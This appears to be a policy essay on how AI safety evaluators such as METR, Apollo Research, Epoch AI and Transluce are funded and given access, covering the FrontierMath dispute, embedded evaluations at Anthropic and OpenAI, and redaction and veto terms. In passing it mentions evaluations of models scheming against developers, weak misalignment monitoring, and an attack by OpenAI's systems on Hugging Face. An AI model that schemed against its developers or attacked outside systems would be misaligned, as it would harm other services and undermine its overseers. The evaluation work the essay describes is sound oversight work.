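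Some of the philanthropists also have ties to AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is a main donor behind Coefficient. Tallinn has given to Epoch directly and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch and METR. Schmidt's foundation also supports both. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, those building the most advanced systems, but the wording of that ban does not cover investors. Donors' investments do not necessarily influence their giving, and Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

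Government grants can also include company money. In 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as well as public bodies. A researcher who refuses company money would have to decide whether a grant from this fund counts.

### What the written rules refuse

| Organisation | What it accepts | What it refuses |
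|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, government contracts, free tokens and model access from AI companies | Payment from AI companies, donations from frontier-company employees |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from the companies it evaluates | Fees that depend on the result, other grants or investments from those companies |
| Epoch AI | Donations, contracts with AI companies and governments | No category of funder |
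| AI Now Institute | Money from donors that are not companies | All corporate donors, including technology companies |

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, began at New York University and adopted its funding rule when it became independent in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that runs automated checks on such claims. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy takes money from philanthropies, individuals and allied governments and relies on keeping editorial control, according to the same site.

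METR and Apollo do similar work under opposite rules on payment. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as in larger, established industries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest pressure. But a company that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next, so Apollo's future income may still depend on what it finds.

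METR takes no fees, but it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens that save an organisation $2 million are worth as much to it as a $2 million grant. METR's rule therefore excludes company cash but allows a company subsidy, which METR discloses.

Epoch asks potential partners for full editorial independence and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic but, unlike for donations, gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether OpenAI has been a minor or major client. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. The portfolio is diversified, but investors read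 the forecasts and test results that Epoch publishes.

### FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known company contract was for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch announced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Most of the problems have to stay secret, because a model trained on them may repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out.

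In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's mathematics benchmark, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians involved had not known about OpenAI's support.

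Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming the funder until around o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for independent tests. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

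When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the December result came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the arrangement was a bad one even if OpenAI kept its promise, because Epoch could not prove that it had, and the funder was also competing for the best score.

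The secrecy about OpenAI's funding also harmed the mathematicians. Some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, just as physicists refused missile-defence money in the 1980s, but they couldn't refuse a funder they didn't know about. Disclosure at the start would have given them that choice. The problem of data access would still have required a written ban on training and a larger set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

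A rule against company money would have solved both problems, but the benchmark might have been smaller or come later. Philanthropies paid for some of the later work. Coefficient gave $70,000 for improvements two months after the dispute, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a new set of unsolved problems. Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI and lists two FrontierMath projects with the company in 2026, one of them an audit of the data.

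### METR's review of Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

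Five days later METR published a severe review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had raised its rating there of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

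METR had agreed to do this review before the October announcement, under older terms, so the new access did not produce the criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and said that none of its conclusions changed.

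The review is good evidence that an evaluator that takes no company fees can publish harsh criticism of a company that has a veto. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

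The evidence is weaker on whether refusing money made the difference. Nobody knows what a paid evaluator would have written about the same report, and METR differs from paid evaluators in its staff and methods as well as its funding. If Anthropic had vetoed an earlier review by another organisation, outsiders might never have learned that it existed. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. A harder test would be a review that rated the risk as high just before a planned model release.

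### What remains after refusing payment

An evaluator that takes no money still has something to lose. Suppose a company pays an evaluator B a year, the evaluator values its access at A, and a harsh report raises the chance that the company ends the relationship by q. The expected cost of the harsh report is then

q × (A + B).

If the evaluator refuses payment, B is zero and the cost falls to q × A. For example, with invented figures of $1 million for fees (B), $3 million for the value of access (A) and 10% for q, the cost falls from $400,000 to $300,000. Refusing payment helps little when access is worth much more than the fee.

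Access probably matters more for this kind of work. Evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught recent incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally for months before release, and philanthropists cannot buy evaluators access to those models.

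Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with the companies and that this had shaped the process, which let a company drop out quietly. METR must also keep information confidential in return for access. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality, which cover technical information, its relationships with the companies and its own funding.

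Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these staff from an audit.

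The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot expel its supervisors. The comparison with accountants is less damaging, since accountants also take fees from the companies they audit, which METR refuses to do. A company that has publicly promised to admit evaluators would embarrass itself by expelling them over an unfavourable report, so q may be small. The social ties and the company's power to revoke access would remain even if METR paid for every token it used.

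### Redaction, delay and veto

OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the fullest account of its terms. The table compares them with those of two METR publications on Anthropic.

| Term | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
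|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal risk report | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews | A few models, selected evaluations, past transcripts |
| Veto | Yes | No | No, but no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any part | Any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Disclosure | METR reported no redactions | METR could say whether findings depended on redacted evidence | Transluce may say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

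Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over what the embedded METR team publishes. Its right to redact mattered a great deal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment, on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

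METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This motive is reasonable, but in this case it is hard to separate from a less reasonable one, because how much AI speeds up a company's research is both a trade secret and what the public needs to know to judge the risk.

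Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR compare Anthropic's public and private claims, which an outside evaluator with only the public report could not have done. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

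OpenAI's terms give it more control in some respects. Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing but pays no fee. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about it. Since OpenAI decides which models to release, it can in effect block publication of some findings, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

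Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's wording quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no trace in the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Rights of this kind, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency", at least let readers see where information is missing.

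OpenAI can also request publication delays, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure periods for this purpose. The redaction summaries in METR's November reports mention no such right for Anthropic. A few weeks' delay can protect users while a company fixes a security flaw, but it could also postpone a warning until after a model's release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access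 is not comparable to an employee's.

Redaction makes an evaluator's finances more important, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the people who did. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. METR's November assessment illustrates the point. A fee from Anthropic would have given readers a reason not to trust the people who had seen the evidence.

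### If an organisation refuses company money

The likely effect of refusing AI company money depends on how much the research needs the company. Research on public data or policy needs little from it, so while philanthropic money is plentiful, it is likely to replace company funding. Epoch could probably have kept tracking data centres and chip sales without any AI company contracts. Tests of released models could also continue, since anyone can pay for access to them, but they would cost more.

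For work on unreleased models, the effect of a funding rule depends on whether the organisation also refuses access. If it refuses money but accepts access, as METR does, the same work can continue with another funder. If the company provides free tokens, though, it still bears part of the cost in a form the rule allows, which comes close to relabelling the funding. If the organisation refuses access as well, the work is more likely to move elsewhere than to be lost, because the company can invite someone else. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations.

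When an organisation walks away from a company, its replacement may study the same topic but scrutinise the company less. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. It may be very useful, but it won't tell the public much about whether OpenAI's assurances are sound.

An evaluator without access might also redirect its work to public models, a small change of subject that costs little by Myers's estimates. But outside evaluators are least needed for these models, because thousands of other people can test them.

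Funding restrictions can also change where researchers work. METR's founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire researchers who could work at the AI companies, and compete with company salaries without company money. If it can't raise enough, some of these researchers will do safety work inside the companies, where they will know more about the models but be less free to publish.

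Credibility is the best argument for refusing a company's money, and it applies most strongly to organisations that judge the company on evidence outsiders cannot see. An organisation with public data and methods has less reason to refuse, because others can repeat its work, so full disclosure of the funding may be enough. The choice of funder mattered more for the FrontierMath benchmark than it would for an ordinary dataset, because the benchmark had to stay secret to work.

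The main drawback of refusing company money is dependence on a few philanthropists. Epoch accepts company contracts and still received 96% of its listed donations from one source, so refusal is not the only cause of concentrated funding, but it would remove one alternative. A philanthropic funder with general aims about AI risk has less interest than a company in whether a particular model looks safe. However, it may have views on which risks deserve attention, and an organisation that doubts those views has few other places to apply. This matters more for the choice of research questions than for the findings of a particular evaluation.

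### If an organisation refuses military money

METR's account of its funding, Apollo's norms and Epoch's list of funders do not mention military money. METR and Epoch list no defence ministries among their donors, so a ban on military money at either would probably change nothing at first, much like the Icelandic institute's clause.

The difficulty would be deciding what the ban covered. The British AI Security Institute, one of METR's donors, is a civilian body, but the government, which gave it that name in 2025, announced at the same time that it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In the same year the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A ban on direct military donors would not cover any of these ties, but extending it to partners with military income might prevent METR from evaluating the companies it was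 founded to study.

A ban would have more effect on university groups that work on AI safety with defence grants. DARPA's GARD programme aimed to protect machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, and Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of its teams. If a university in such a team refused the money, DARPA could fund another university or a company, so the research would most likely move elsewhere. The researchers might also find a civilian funder, because hospitals need image classifiers that are hard to fool too.

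Researchers could easily relabel their work to fit a funding rule, since the same method protects a medical scanner and a targeting system. Research is less likely to be lost than it was for Pentagon-funded physicists in the 1970s, because companies and philanthropies now pay for AI research that only governments would have funded then.
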